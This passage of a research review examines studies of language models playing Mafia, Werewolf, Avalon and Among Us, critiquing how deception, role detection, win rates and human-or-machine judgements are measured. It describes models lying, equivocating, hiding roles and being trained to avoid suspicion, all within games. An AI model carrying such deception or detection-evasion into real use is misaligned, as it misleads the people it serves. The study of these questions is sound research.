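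The paper's own examples suggest that the detector's mistakes may not reflect the mafiosi's skill at deception. In one game, GPT-4-Turbo named Ronny, a bystander, as a mafioso, partly because other players kept voting for him and partly because he had hinted that others were steering the conversation. Kao and colleagues credit the mafiosi with behaving like bystanders, but Ronny's own behavior made him look guilty, which may have had nothing to do with their skill. In another prediction for the same game, GPT-4-Turbo suspected Elliot for accusing and voting against River, who really was a mafioso. Mafiosi seldom vote against each other, so this looks like poor reasoning by the detector rather than clever deception by River.

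A low score may also reflect a weak detector. GPT-4-Turbo is far behind the best models of 2026, and a stronger model might find mafiosi that it missed. The score also doesn't show whether a person would have been fooled, because Kao and colleagues did not ask people to read either set of transcripts. *RogueAI* (2026) distinguishes tests of how well models deceive one another from tests of whether a human can detect a model's deception.

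The paper doesn't report how often the GPT-4o bystanders caught the mafiosi, but we can partly infer this from the length of the games. With ten players and a daytime start, a game can end on day 2 only if the first two votes remove both mafiosi. Three of the 35 games ended then, so in at least those three the mafiosi did not deceive the other players for long. Random votes would remove both mafiosi this quickly in 2.5% of games (2/10 × 1/8), or about one in 35.

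### A different opening changes the odds

Models replaced the human bystanders as well as the mafiosi. The players' motives also changed, because the human players earned the same whether they won or lost, while GPT-4o's prompts assigned it a side and stated that side's goal. The games are even less comparable in *The Werewolf Among Us*, a class project by Jonnalagadda and Jones (2025), which compares 19 model games of ordinary Werewolf with 163 human games, mostly of One Night.

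Kao and colleagues meant to copy the rules of the human games, but their games open with a day instead of a night. By the end of day 1, a human game has normally lost one player to the mafia, and that player must be a bystander. A model game has no such victim until the following night. At every stage, the detector can therefore rule out one more player in a human game than in a model game.

The paper's random baseline, like Yoo and Kim's, ignores these deaths. It comes to 37.77% for the model games and 40.29% for the human ones. If a guesser rules out the mafia's victim, nine candidates remain on day 1 of a ten-player human game, and two random names include at least one mafioso 41.7% of the time. The same calculation gives the other guessing rates below:

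| Record up to | Guessing, model games | GPT-4-Turbo, model games | Guessing, human games | GPT-4-Turbo, human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 37.8% | 31.4% | 41.7% | 46.4% |
| Day 2 | 41.7% | 51.4% | 46.4% | 57.1% |
| Day 3 | 46.4% | 68.8% | 52.4% | 73.9% |
| Day 4 | 52.4% | 78.0% | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| All | 42.7% | 52.3% | 47.7% | 58.6% |

As the detector, GPT-4-Turbo beat guessing by 9.6 percentage points on the model games and 10.9 on the human games. But the human games averaged only 9.46 players, which would raise the overall guessing rate for those games to roughly 51% and reduce the detector's lead on them to about 8 points. Relative to guessing, the models had no clear advantage over the people in avoiding detection.

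This calculation assumes that both sets of transcripts showed who had died at night and that GPT-4-Turbo never named a victim. This is reasonable because the model's published explanations discuss the night deaths, but anyone with the detector's answers could check it.

Almost all the silent players in the human games were bystanders, which may have made those games even easier for the detector. Players in the GPT-4o games averaged about 27 messages each, so silence probably offered few clues there.

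The table also casts doubt on the paper's statement that accuracy was consistently above chance. On day 1, GPT-4-Turbo scored below guessing on the model games and only slightly above it on the human ones. It did better once there were several votes and deaths to compare. Yoo and Kim, whose two accuracy measures the study borrowed, had similar results with GPT-4. When they removed the votes, the model did no better than guessing up to day 2.

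### Thirty thousand words against four hundred

GPT-4o also talked far more than the people did:

| Average per game | Model games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 268.63 | 72.50 |
| Words per message | 109.98 | 5.93 |
| Total words | About 29,500 | About 430 |
| Days | 3.17 | 3.11 |

A model game therefore contains nearly 70 times as many words as a human game. With two and a half minutes of discussion a day, the GPT-4o players produced about 3,700 words a minute, which no human player could have read. The true difference may be larger, because the human count seems to include more than chat. Ibraheem and colleagues counted 49 messages per game across all 44 games, and the variation they report is too small for any 28 of those games to average 72.5, so Kao and colleagues may also have counted votes or announcements.

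Kao and colleagues argue that the long transcripts are unlikely to have overwhelmed the detector, GPT-4-Turbo, because its accuracy rose as it read more days. The transcripts did fit within the 128,000 tokens that GPT-4-Turbo accepts. But each extra day also adds new votes and another night victim, which could improve accuracy even if the added text made the useful evidence harder to find. The accuracy of guessing alone rises from 37.8% to 52.4% between the first and fourth days of a model game.

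The reply also compares long model transcripts with slightly shorter ones. GPT-4-Turbo did worst on transcripts of a single day of a GPT-4o game, which run to about 9,300 words, over twenty times as many as an entire human game. To separate the effect of length from that of deception, researchers could limit the agents to messages of about six words and run the games again. They could also have another model condense the existing messages, although a summary might remove the wording that gave a mafioso away.

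Long messages could have helped the detector in one respect, because a talkative agent is more likely to mention a voted-out player's role, which would undo the redaction. If GPT-4o recapped the game more often than people did, this could explain some of its high score on day 4. A search of the published transcripts would show how often players mentioned these roles.

Even with transcripts of similar length, a detector may be more accurate on one kind of text for reasons unrelated to deception. In Avalon experiments by Saad and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3-8B was less accurate on model-written games than on human ones with one prompt, and more accurate with another. If lower accuracy meant better deception, the models would have been better deceivers than people under the first prompt and worse under the second. The samples were small, but the reversal is a good reason to test more than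 one detector and more than one prompt.

### Whether the difference is more than chance

If all the samples were independent, comparing 58 correct out of 111 with 51 out of 87 would give z = 0.89 and p = 0.37. If the detector were equally accurate on both kinds of game, a difference at least this large would appear in about 37% of such studies. The exact-match results give z = 1.05 and p = 0.29. Kao and colleagues report no significance test for either comparison.

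Even these figures overstate the evidence, because the same game can count up to four times and a detector that flags the wrong player on day 2 may well flag the same player on day 3. The day 2 results count each game once, and the comparison there is 18 of 35 against 16 of 28 (p = 0.65).

The number of games needed to detect a difference between two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

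for each side, where 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of success. With accuracies of 52.27% and 58.62%, n is about 960 independent games a side. With 35 games and 28 games, the study had an 80% chance of detecting only a difference of about 35 percentage points. It therefore can't rule out that GPT-4o hides a role noticeably better than these players did, or noticeably worse.

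### How model deceivers talk

*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the wording of 5,404 speeches from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf. Wording can show what a model does to avoid suspicion, which can't be seen from accuracy alone. Twelve models played, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each game had three ordinary wolves, a wolf king who could shoot someone on dying, four ordinary villagers and four villagers with special roles.

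As on epicmafia, special roles complicate a study of wording, because a seer, for instance, has inspections to report. Cui and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell special villagers from ordinary ones with 89.8% accuracy, although neither group contained deceivers. The same method separated wolves from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy, so high accuracy doesn't show that a classifier has detected deception. Their main analysis compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers and adjusted for model and speech length.

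Wolves used slightly more words expressing certainty and slightly more expressing uncertainty, with a difference of about 0.07 dictionary matches per 100 words in each case. They also referred to other players more and used fewer aggressive words. They appeared to use more emotional language, but the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002 without one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"). A wolf who calls two matching reports "too much of a coincidence" is using the word to assess evidence rather than to show emotion.

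Three people then rated 392 speeches from 0 to 3 on several qualities without knowing the speakers' roles. Wolves scored higher than other players for explaining themselves more than necessary (by 0.42 points), trying to seem trustworthy (0.32), focusing on themselves (0.26) and showing emotion (0.19). They did not score higher for making confident claims on weak evidence, so their extra words of certainty don't necessarily mean that they were bluffing.

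Cui and colleagues also asked five language models to judge single speeches, half by wolves and half by villagers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Given two examples of each role from the same model, the judges were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time. Without examples, GPT-oss-120b was right 54.6% of the time and recognised only 14.6% of the wolf speeches. The human judges in Bond and DePaulo's review were also right about 54% of the time and trusted too readily, but their bias was much weaker.

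The cues may also differ from model to model. A classifier trained on one model's speeches was right only 52.7% of the time on speeches by the others, where guessing would give about 50%. Results from games with GPT-4o alone, such as those of Kao and colleagues, may therefore be weak evidence about other models.

### Vagueness and outright lies

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) studied a text version of the video game Among Us. Crewmates try to complete tasks while hidden impostors kill them, and everyone meets to discuss suspicions and vote. Llama 3.2, a Meta model from 2024, played every part in 1,100 games of four to eight players.

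Milkowski and Weninger used Gemini, a Google model, to sort the deceptive statements. It classified 91.2% as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Only 2.2% were falsification and 0.7% were concealment, and the rest were missing or unreadable. In a sample of 50 statements, Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time, while two human coders agreed with each other 73% of the time. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages models from stating falsehoods but leaves them free to be vague.

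The 91.2% figure may overstate how often the impostors tried to mislead. The published categories have no label for honest remarks, and the researchers applied them to crewmates as well as impostors. Some of the "equivocation" may just be vague talk. About 98% of the dialogue was suggestions or instructions, such as proposing which room to check next, so players had few occasions to lie outright.

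Equivocation did not clearly help the impostors either, since no form of deception predicted who would win. Games in which players voted out more people contained more equivocation (a correlation of 0.57). Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to pressure, but those games also tend to have more meetings and therefore more statements to count.

### Set beside human cues

Cui and colleagues state that they can't attribute the patterns they found to language models in particular, because they had no human players to compare. The Mafiascum results of de Ruiter and Kachergis allow a rough comparison. Cui and colleagues report a rank correlation for each type of word, which converts to an AUC by adding 1 and halving the result. Values above 0.5 mean that deceivers used more of these words:

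| Type of word | Human mafiosi on Mafiascum | Model wolves |
|---|---|---|
| References to others | 0.533 | 0.547 |
| References to oneself | 0.496–0.499 | 0.512 |
| Negation | 0.496–0.499 | 0.491 |
| Anger or aggression | 0.496–0.499 | 0.444 |

Both groups of deceivers talked slightly more about other people, as did the mafiosi on Mechanical Turk. Except for aggression, the models' values are all about as close to chance as the human ones. The comparison is loose because the word lists, languages and games all differ. The human figures also come from documents averaging 3,940 words, whereas the platform cut each model's speech off at 240 characters. Short texts give noisier scores, which push an AUC towards 0.5, so models may give away more per word than the table suggests.

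The results on hedging differ more clearly from laboratory research. In the meta-analysis that de Ruiter and Kachergis used, deceivers chose fewer tentative words, such as "may" and "perhaps", than honest people did. Cui and colleagues found that model wolves hedged more than villagers, which is closer to the vagueness of the Among Us impostors.

Human mafiosi can be vague too. Ibraheem and colleagues noticed that some claimed to have too little information to choose anyone, saying things like "It's a little early to tell" and "It's a shot in the dark." The mafiosi knew everyone's role, so they were feigning uncertainty. Others made up motives for players they knew to be innocent. One accused a bystander of "killing off Erin who accused him", although the mafia had chosen the victim. Ibraheem and colleagues don't say how often mafiosi used these tactics, so we can't tell from their games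 whether people rely on vagueness less than models do.

People also lie outright when a game calls for it. Novices in the One Night films did so in about a fifth of their identity declarations. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 2.2% from Among Us, which is a share of statements already classed as deceptive. To compare them, researchers would need to apply the same labels to people and models playing the same game.

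The twelve-player games that Yang and colleagues filmed with Chinese students may be a closer human baseline for Cui and colleagues' games, because they have almost the same mix of roles. With transcripts of those games, researchers could count the same words in speeches by people and by models, and have the same raters score both without knowing which were which.

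## Win rates when machines play among people

A model that plays among people has to deceive them, or detect their deception, during the conversation. Most studies of such games compare how often the model's side won with how often people's side won.

### What a win rate measures

Teams in Werewolf win or lose together, so a player's win rate is the share of games their team won. A werewolf voted out on the first day still wins if a partner survives to the end, and a villager who votes for the wrong person every time wins if the others vote well. *Helmsman of the Masses?* (2024), a small test with eight students, ended each game as soon as the human player was eliminated, so its results can't include games that the human's team would have won after that.

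Win rates depend partly on how well players hide their role as werewolves or detect werewolves as villagers, but also on the rules, which give the two sides very different chances. Suppose a seven-player game has two werewolves and opens with a night. If each vote removes a random player and nobody uses a special power, the honest side wins only by removing a werewolf at both of the first two votes, which happens in 2/6 × 1/4 = 8% of games. The werewolves win the other 92% without having to deceive anybody. Adding a Doctor who protects themselves every night raises the honest side's win rate to about 16% if the werewolves choose their victims at random. A werewolf win rate of 67% in this game therefore means that the honest side is doing much better than blind voting, even though that rate may sound like successful deception.

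### Deep Wolf

*Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (Shibata, Miki and Nakamura, 2023) describes Deep Wolf, an agent built for a five-player game with one werewolf, one betrayer, one seer and two villagers. The betrayer is on the werewolf's side but looks like a villager to the seer.

The researchers recorded 48 text games among 15 people, who wrote in Japanese, and translated 32 of the games into English for training. They fine-tuned a language model with about 140 million parameters to estimate the chance of winning, given the game so far and a possible next move. During a game, Deep Wolf scores about 100 lines that people in the same role typed in the recorded games and sends the one with the highest estimate, so any lie it sends was written by a person.

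| Role | Deep Wolf | People in the same set of games | People in the 48 all-human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Betrayer | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Seer | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Villager | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Deep Wolf matched the average person as a villager or betrayer and won less often as a werewolf or seer. Shibata and colleagues call the two shortfalls significant, but they report neither a test nor the number of games. Deep Wolf's win rates could have come from 2 wins in 7 games, 4 in 9, 1 in 4 and 5 in 9. If the samples were that small, a werewolf with a 52% chance of winning each game would do at least as badly as Deep Wolf about one time in five.

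The 0.52 may also be too high a baseline. When a person was the werewolf, Deep Wolf was usually on the other side, sometimes as a weak seer. This could explain why human werewolves won more often than in the all-human games.

The paper includes one game that Deep Wolf won as the werewolf. A villager voted for it on the first day, and the seer exposed it on the second, when only the seer, the betrayer and Deep Wolf were left. The betrayer then proposed "a power play" and joined Deep Wolf in voting out the seer.

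### An agent that chooses among three statements

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, a different team from the one behind *CSP4SDG*, ran a much larger experiment. Their seven-player game has two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and three villagers. The agent uses GPT-3.5 and decides what to say in three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 sorts the record of the game into facts, potential truths and potential deceptions, and guesses every player's role.
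2. It proposes three statements that follow different strategies. In one example, a werewolf could pretend to be the Seer and accuse a rival, direct suspicion at two other players, or say that it would rather listen.
3. A small network, trained by reinforcement learning, gives each statement a probability, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities.

The agent chooses its votes and night actions in a similar way. The network learned by playing against earlier versions of itself and language models with fixed styles, never against people. The researchers compared the agent with a plain one that does the first step and then produces a single action. Such an agent has habits that opponents can exploit, such as a tendency to kill Player 0 on the first night when it was a werewolf.

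Xu and colleagues recruited 160 people and told them which players were AI agents. In one set-up, each of 20 people played ten games with six copies of the trained agent. In the other, 140 people formed 20 groups of seven. Each group played ten games with the trained agent in place of one member, ten with the plain agent and ten with no AI. Each win rate below comes from 100 games. The honest side includes the Seer and the Doctor.

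| Player being scored | Honest side, with six trained agents | Werewolf, with six trained agents | Honest side, with six people | Werewolf, with six people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Trained agent | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Person | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

In games with six people, the trained agent won about as often as a person in either role. Xu and colleagues call this human-level performance, but 100 games are too few to establish that precisely. If the games are independent, the agent's true win rate as a werewolf could be from 12 points below a person's to 14 points above. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take nearly 700 games each for the agent and the human players. Even the trained agent's 13-point lead over the plain agent as a werewolf falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

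Each rate in the paper is followed by an undefined number in brackets, as in 0.66 (0.08). The standard error of a rate of 0.66 over 100 games is 0.05. The bracketed numbers range from 0.03 to 0.08, so they are probably something else, such as the variation between groups of players.

In an all-human game, a werewolf's win rate is how often human werewolves beat human villagers, so the human baseline doesn't isolate one person's skill either. The honest side's win rate of 0.38 over 100 games measures the same thing, since the werewolves won the other 62%. Combining the two sets of games gives human werewolves a win rate of 64% over 200 games.

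### One person among eight machines

Wu and colleagues ran about 200 nine-player games, each with one human player from a group of 12. Their AI players used a separately trained module to decide how to vote and what each speech should claim. A language model, either GPT-4 or a smaller fine-tuned one, then put the claims into words. Because AI werewolves tended to give themselves away, the researchers added a filter that rejected speeches that didn't match the module's instructions.

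| Player | Honest side | Werewolf | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 35.3% | 59.4% | 40.5% |
| AI with GPT-4 | 37.3% | 65.0% | 46.9% |
| AI with the fine-tuned model | 36.0% | 62.6% | 45.3% |

The last column makes people look worse than they were. The percentages imply that the person was a werewolf in only about 22% of games, compared with about 35% for each AI player, and werewolves win more often. With the same mix of roles as the AI players, people would have won about 44% of their games. They played only about 43 games as werewolves, so their win rate in that role has a standard error of 7 or 8 points, and the remaining gap could easily be chance.

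Wu and colleagues report that people often found AI werewolves suspicious, for example because they all voted for the same player. They also note that these werewolves won less often than in games without people, where the same two kinds of agent won 74% to 81% of their games as werewolves. But all the games without people included weaker agents that lacked the trained module, and replacing those agents would have strengthened the honest side even if the human had noticed nothing.

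The researchers did not test one AI player among eight people, a setup they considered difficult because people's strategies and ways of speaking vary so much. In the games they did run, a werewolf mainly had to fool AI players.

### Games with models from 2026

*Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the most recent models in any of these mixed games, including Gemini 3.5 and DeepSeek V4, which played alongside models as old as GPT-3.5.

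He et al. first gave twelve models a questionnaire that scored them from 0 (compliant, or inclined to accommodate others) to 100 (persuasive). All the models averaged near the persuasive end, from 86.0 for GLM 4 to 94.6 for Kimi K2. In eight-player Werewolf with random roles, the more compliant models won 54% to 57% of their games, and the more persuasive ones won 40% to 51%. The researchers conclude that compliance helps honest players cooperate and helps werewolves hide.

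They also ran 20 games with each of six fixed line-ups. The published accuracy figures imply that GLM 4 and Doubao 1.5, the two most compliant models, were the werewolves in two of these line-ups. The pair won nine of 20 games when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 played the Seer and Witch, but only four when Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 did. The difference may be chance, but it is also consistent with werewolves' win rates depending heavily on their opponents.

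For the mixed games, He and colleagues recruited 20 people and kept 12, partly by excluding those who scored below 35 on the questionnaire. One person played with seven models in each of 20 games:

| Person's role | Games the person's team won | Wins for the same side in the closest model-only line-up |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side | 7 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
| Werewolf | 8 of 10 | 9 of 20 |

He and colleagues consider these results broadly consistent with the model-only games. Taken at face value, the results suggest that a person makes a better werewolf than the model they replaced, but with ten games the true win rate could be anywhere from 49% to 94%.

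The models may also have had little freedom to deceive. In the first speeches of a sample game, four models from different companies began with the same sentence, "I will first look at speeches and votes rather than locking in a judgment," and the other three shared a different opening. The game software probably shaped these speeches more than the models did, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models can deceive people.

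### From equal wins to equal deception

A model and a person who win equally often as werewolves may not be equally good at deception, partly because teammates can hide differences in skill. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, tested this in Avalon with a team of four honest players. They replaced weak agents one at a time with a stronger agent, GRAIL, which combines GPT-4.1 with a probability model of the hidden roles. The team won 8 of 40 games with no GRAIL agents, 9 with one and 27 with four. A test that added only one GRAIL agent to a weak team would have made GRAIL look hardly any better than the agent it replaced. GRAIL also won 67% of its games against human novices, but it only plays the honest side, so this result is not evidence about hiding a role.

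A weak player can benefit from teammates too. Xu and colleagues reproduce a game in which their agent played the Doctor among six people. On the first day, a human werewolf falsely claimed to be the Seer. The agent believed the claim and said the group should eliminate the real Seer, but then voted for a villager instead. That night it used its power to protect the werewolf. The human players voted out one werewolf without the agent's help, and on the second day the real Seer proved their identity by logic. The agent then voted for the remaining werewolf and was credited with a win.

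People may also judge a known machine differently. After the Doctor backed the false Seer, one human wrote that the two were "on the same side or just stupid." People might suspect a human player who behaved this way, but they can blame a machine's odd behaviour on bad programming. Some may also vote against a machine because it is one. Xu and colleagues' results can't show which effect was stronger, because everybody knew who the agents were.

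The format of the discussion also matters. In Xu and colleagues' game, players speak once a day in a fixed order, which Kao and colleagues suggest may favour the agents. Turn-taking may also help deceivers in general. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes experiments by Huang and Xiao in which groups of 8 to 46 language-model agents played Mafia. The agents identified the hidden players better when everyone could send messages simultaneously than when no one could, but turn-taking removed most of this benefit. If people react the same way, turn-taking would raise the win rates of both human and machine werewolves.

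Werewolves can also improve their chances without talking, by killing the right person at night. Xu and colleagues tested versions of their agent against the full version. As werewolves, agents without the trained network won 61% of games. Using the network only for votes and night actions raised this to 66%, and using it for statements as well raised it to 70%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but if they are real, more than half of the improvement came from votes and night actions.

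Talk still matters greatly to the honest side. When the honest agents had to send empty messages, their win rate fell from 30% to 6%, close to the 8% expected from blind voting.

### Counting votes instead

Votes can show more directly than win rates how well a player hides a hostile role. Researchers could count the votes the player draws from the honest side and compare that count with the number expected from random voting. At the first vote in Xu and colleagues' game, after one death, four honest players each choose among five others. Random voting would therefore give each werewolf an average of 0.8 honest votes, and a good deceiver should draw fewer.

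In the printed Deep Wolf game, two of the honest players' four votes were for Deep Wolf. Random voting would have given it 1.25 on average (three votes at one chance in four, and one at one in two). By this measure Deep Wolf hid its role badly, even though it won. However, the seer cast one of the two votes after inspecting Deep Wolf, not in reaction to anything it had written, and researchers should count such votes separately.

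*CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports the votes players received as well as their win rates. Sixteen volunteers each played five games of five-player Werewolf with four AI agents, which spoke through animated avatars. The researchers' own agent, based on the 2024 model Qwen2.5, received an average of 0.21 votes per game, compared with 0.31 for the human players. The agent's win rate was 46.8%, and the humans' was 45.2%.

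The vote counts combine games as a werewolf with games as a villager, so they don't show how well anyone hid a hostile role. They also seem inconsistent, because the volunteers could cast at most one vote per game, but the published averages would add up to 1.64 human votes per game if the five kinds of agent appeared equally often.

The natural measure of role detection is the accuracy of a player's own votes. *SocialGym* (2026) uses this measure in games between models, counting an honest player's vote as correct if it names a living werewolf. It then compares each model's accuracy with the chance rate for the same votes. In the game printed by Xu and colleagues, the Doctor won but would score one out of two on this measure.

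In mixed play, researchers would need to record votes against a model separately for each role, and do the same for people in the same seats. The votes against a model when it plays a villager would then show how much of the suspicion is unrelated to its role.

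## Whether people can tell which player is the machine

Xu and colleagues told players which participants were AI agents, so their games can't show whether anyone would have noticed. Two later studies hid the agents among people and asked the players to identify them. In one, 59.6% of answers were correct, compared with about 15% expected from guessing. In the other, people identified the best agent 48.9% of the time. The published results of that study don't show how often guessing would be right, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

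### One agent among seven people

In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) ran 21 games of text-based Mafia with 64 people, who played 2.25 games each on average. Each game had seven to twelve players, including one agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024. The researchers told everyone that one player was an AI, but not which one, and gave people new names for every game.

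Players could write whenever they liked. The agent, like those of Kao and colleagues, uses a scheduler prompt to decide when to speak and a generator prompt to decide what to say. The scheduler prompt encourages the agent to talk if it has sent fewer than 1/n of the messages, where n is the number of players remaining, and to hold back if it has sent more. The generator prompt specifies one short, casual, unpunctuated message in the style of the latest ones. The software then waits one second per word to imitate typing.

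This worked well for timing. The gaps between the agent's messages were much like those between people's, only slightly less varied. The wording was less convincing:

| Average per player | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in a daytime phase | 4.54 | 4.28 |
| Words per message | 4.19 | 10.67 |
| Repeated messages in a game | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Different words used in a game | 31.56 | 66.67 |

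In an example from the paper, the agent plays a mafioso called Jackie. Half a minute into the game it writes "i dont know yet what my thoughts are still figuring it out", and another player points out that the game has only just started.

A classifier separated the agent's messages from people's with an F1 of 0.98. That score may overstate how well it tells them apart, because Eckhaus and colleagues don't describe testing it on messages it had not seen in training. The agent sent only 211 of the 2,558 messages, and a classifier with many inputs can fit so few examples almost perfectly. The same method separated mafiosi from bystanders with an F1 of 0.88, far above the 0.50 that Ibraheem and colleagues reached on unseen games. If the data included night messages, they would also have raised the 0.88, since only mafiosi write at night.

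After each game, people named the player they thought was the AI, and 59.6% of the answers were right. That is about four times the rate expected from guessing, since the games averaged 7.86 players and a random choice among the roughly seven others would be right about 15% of the time. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people struggled to detect the agent.

Part of the players' success may have come from practice. The researchers revealed the agent after every game, so anyone who played again already knew its style. The paper doesn't give separate results for people's first games. Players could also share their suspicions in the chat, so four correct answers in one game may reflect one person's insight.

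Once they knew which player was the agent, people rated it from 1 to 5. It scored 3.19 for timing, 2.99 for the relevance of its messages and 2.63 for its similarity to a human.

### An agent trained on experts' games

*Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much stronger agent, MaKTO, for nine-player Werewolf in Chinese. Each game has three werewolves, three ordinary villagers, a Seer, a Witch and a Guard. The researchers collected 331 training games from 17 experienced players, who wrote down their reasons for every action, speech and vote. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model from 2024, in two stages.

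The first stage trained the model by imitation. The training data included the game's jargon, such as "Goldwater" for a player whom the Seer has checked and found innocent. It also included written advice on tactics and about 12,000 examples from the experts' games, with the reasoning before each decision.

In the second stage, the model played against a mixture of other models, and the researchers labeled 20,000 of the resulting decisions as desirable or unacceptable. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only one such label per decision, whereas many similar methods need a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. This suits a game where the same situation rarely recurs. The researchers judged decisions individually because a player can make bad choices and still win. For example, a werewolf's speech was desirable if the player survived the vote, and unacceptable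 if it drew more than half of the villagers' votes. The second stage therefore rewarded the model for not looking like a werewolf, and rewarded it for sounding human only indirectly, if at all.

Ye and colleagues also tested role detection on 51 games that they had kept out of the training data. They compared the honest players' own votes with the votes that models would have cast:

| Voter | Votes for a werewolf |
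|---|---|
| Experienced players | 76.7% |
| MaKTO | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.4% |

This comparison is fairer than Yoo and Kim's because the models judge from a player's position in the game. With 484 votes, the gap between MaKTO and the experts could easily be due to chance. The experts were far more accurate than the bystanders in Yoo and Kim's games, who were right about 31% of the time, but a Seer who can check players makes werewolves easier to find.

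The researchers then recruited 14 people who had each played over 1,000 games. In 20 head-to-head games, MaKTO controlled either the whole honest side or all three werewolves, and people played the other side. MaKTO won five of ten games as the honest side and seven of ten as the werewolves. Its overall win rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%, so it could be clearly weaker or clearly stronger than these players. Another 30 games each included two to seven people and a random mix of agents. MaKTO won 61.8% of its games in this setting, while the people won 54% on average.

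### Why a catch rate needs a second number

In both sets of games, each person had to label every other player as human or AI. Ye and colleagues had not told them beforehand that any AI would be playing.

| Agent | How often people labelled it as AI |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.6% |
| Agent modelled on that of Wu and colleagues | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B after imitation only | 53.0% |
| MaKTO | 48.9% |

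Ye and colleagues describe 48.9% as below random chance and conclude that MaKTO passes this version of the Turing test. But 50% is the chance rate only for a person who labels half of all players as AI. Someone who can't tell the difference could catch anywhere from none of the machines to all of them, depending on how many players they label as AI.

The catch rates should be compared with how often the same people labelled a human as AI, but the results table gives rates only for the agents. The next table shows how much the missing rate matters by converting each catch rate into how often the judges would correctly pick the machine from a pair of one machine and one human. The conversion assumes that their impressions of both follow normal distributions with equal spread.

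| Humans labelled as AI | MaKTO against one human | GPT-4o against one human |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 92% |
| 30% | 64% | 81% |
| 48.9% | 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 42% | 63% |

People recognized MaKTO as AI half the time. It was indistinguishable from a human only if they also labelled about half of the humans as AI. If they rarely mistook humans for AI, they could tell MaKTO from a human quite well. By the same conversion, the Mafia players who named the Llama agent would pick it from a pair of the agent and a human about 86% of the time.

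The mix of people and machines in each game doesn't support 50% as the chance rate either. In the head-to-head games, a human werewolf judged two people and six machines, while a human on the honest side judged five people and three machines. A person who knew these proportions and labelled players at random to match them would, on average, correctly identify 75% of the machines as a werewolf and 37.5% on the honest side.

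The ranking of the agents is more trustworthy than the 48.9% figure because the same group of people judged them all. But MaKTO was the only agent in the head-to-head games, so its rate comes partly from games the other agents didn't play.

Chance rates for identifying machines depend on what judges have to do:

| Task | Chance rate |
|---|---|
| Choose between one human and one machine | 50% |
| Name the only machine in a seven-player game | 16.7% |
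| Name the only machine in a twelve-player game | 9.1% |
| Label each player as human or machine | The rate at which the judge labels humans as machines |

A habit of suspecting everyone doesn't help a judge who must choose between one human and one machine. Jones and Bergen used this design for five-minute conversations, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) uses their transcripts to test language models as judges. When people judge players one at a time, researchers need to report both how often they mistake humans for machines and how often they mistake machines for humans. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group conversations in which nobody knows how many participants are machines. Everyone names those they think are human, and the paper reports precision and recall as well as accuracy.

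The rate at which people mistake humans for bots can change how their success at spotting bots is interpreted. In *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), over 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot. People who had talked to a bot guessed correctly 60% of the time, which the researchers call not much higher than chance. However, this was below the rate for all conversations, so people must have recognised humans more than 60% of the time. They therefore labelled fewer than 40% of humans as bots, compared with 60% of bots, a gap of over 20 percentage points.

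### What gives a machine away

MaKTO's ability to pass as human seems to come mostly from copying people. Training on the experts' games alone brought the catch rate down to 53.0%, and the second stage lowered it by only another four points. Ye and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's high catch rate to its speaking style and voting, both of which differed from people's.

Prompts alone were less effective. Eckhaus and colleagues repeatedly told Llama to be brief, but its messages were still two and a half times as long as people's. West and Fendt (2025), in *An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance*, quote lines from earlier Avalon bots and argue that these lines are easy to recognise as a bot's because they are clear but too formal. Their own bots fill in about 100 templates, such as "X is resistance", instead of writing with a language model, and choose a line that fits the bot's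 inferences about the game.

These templates separate the two kinds of disguise unusually well, because every bot talks like an ordinary honest player even when it is a spy. A person who recognised the templates would know that the player was a machine, but could not tell its role from what it said.

Players can also recognise a machine by what it talks about. The eight students in *Helmsman of the Masses?* played with GLM-3, a Chinese model, and all said in interviews that the models were easy to recognise. The models kept urging others to share more information instead of analysing the game. They also made false claims, such as accusing a player of staying silent when that player's turn had not yet come. But each student played alone with six models, so there was no other human to mistake for a machine. The interviews are therefore useful for describing the models' habits, but they don't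 show how often people can tell a machine from a human.

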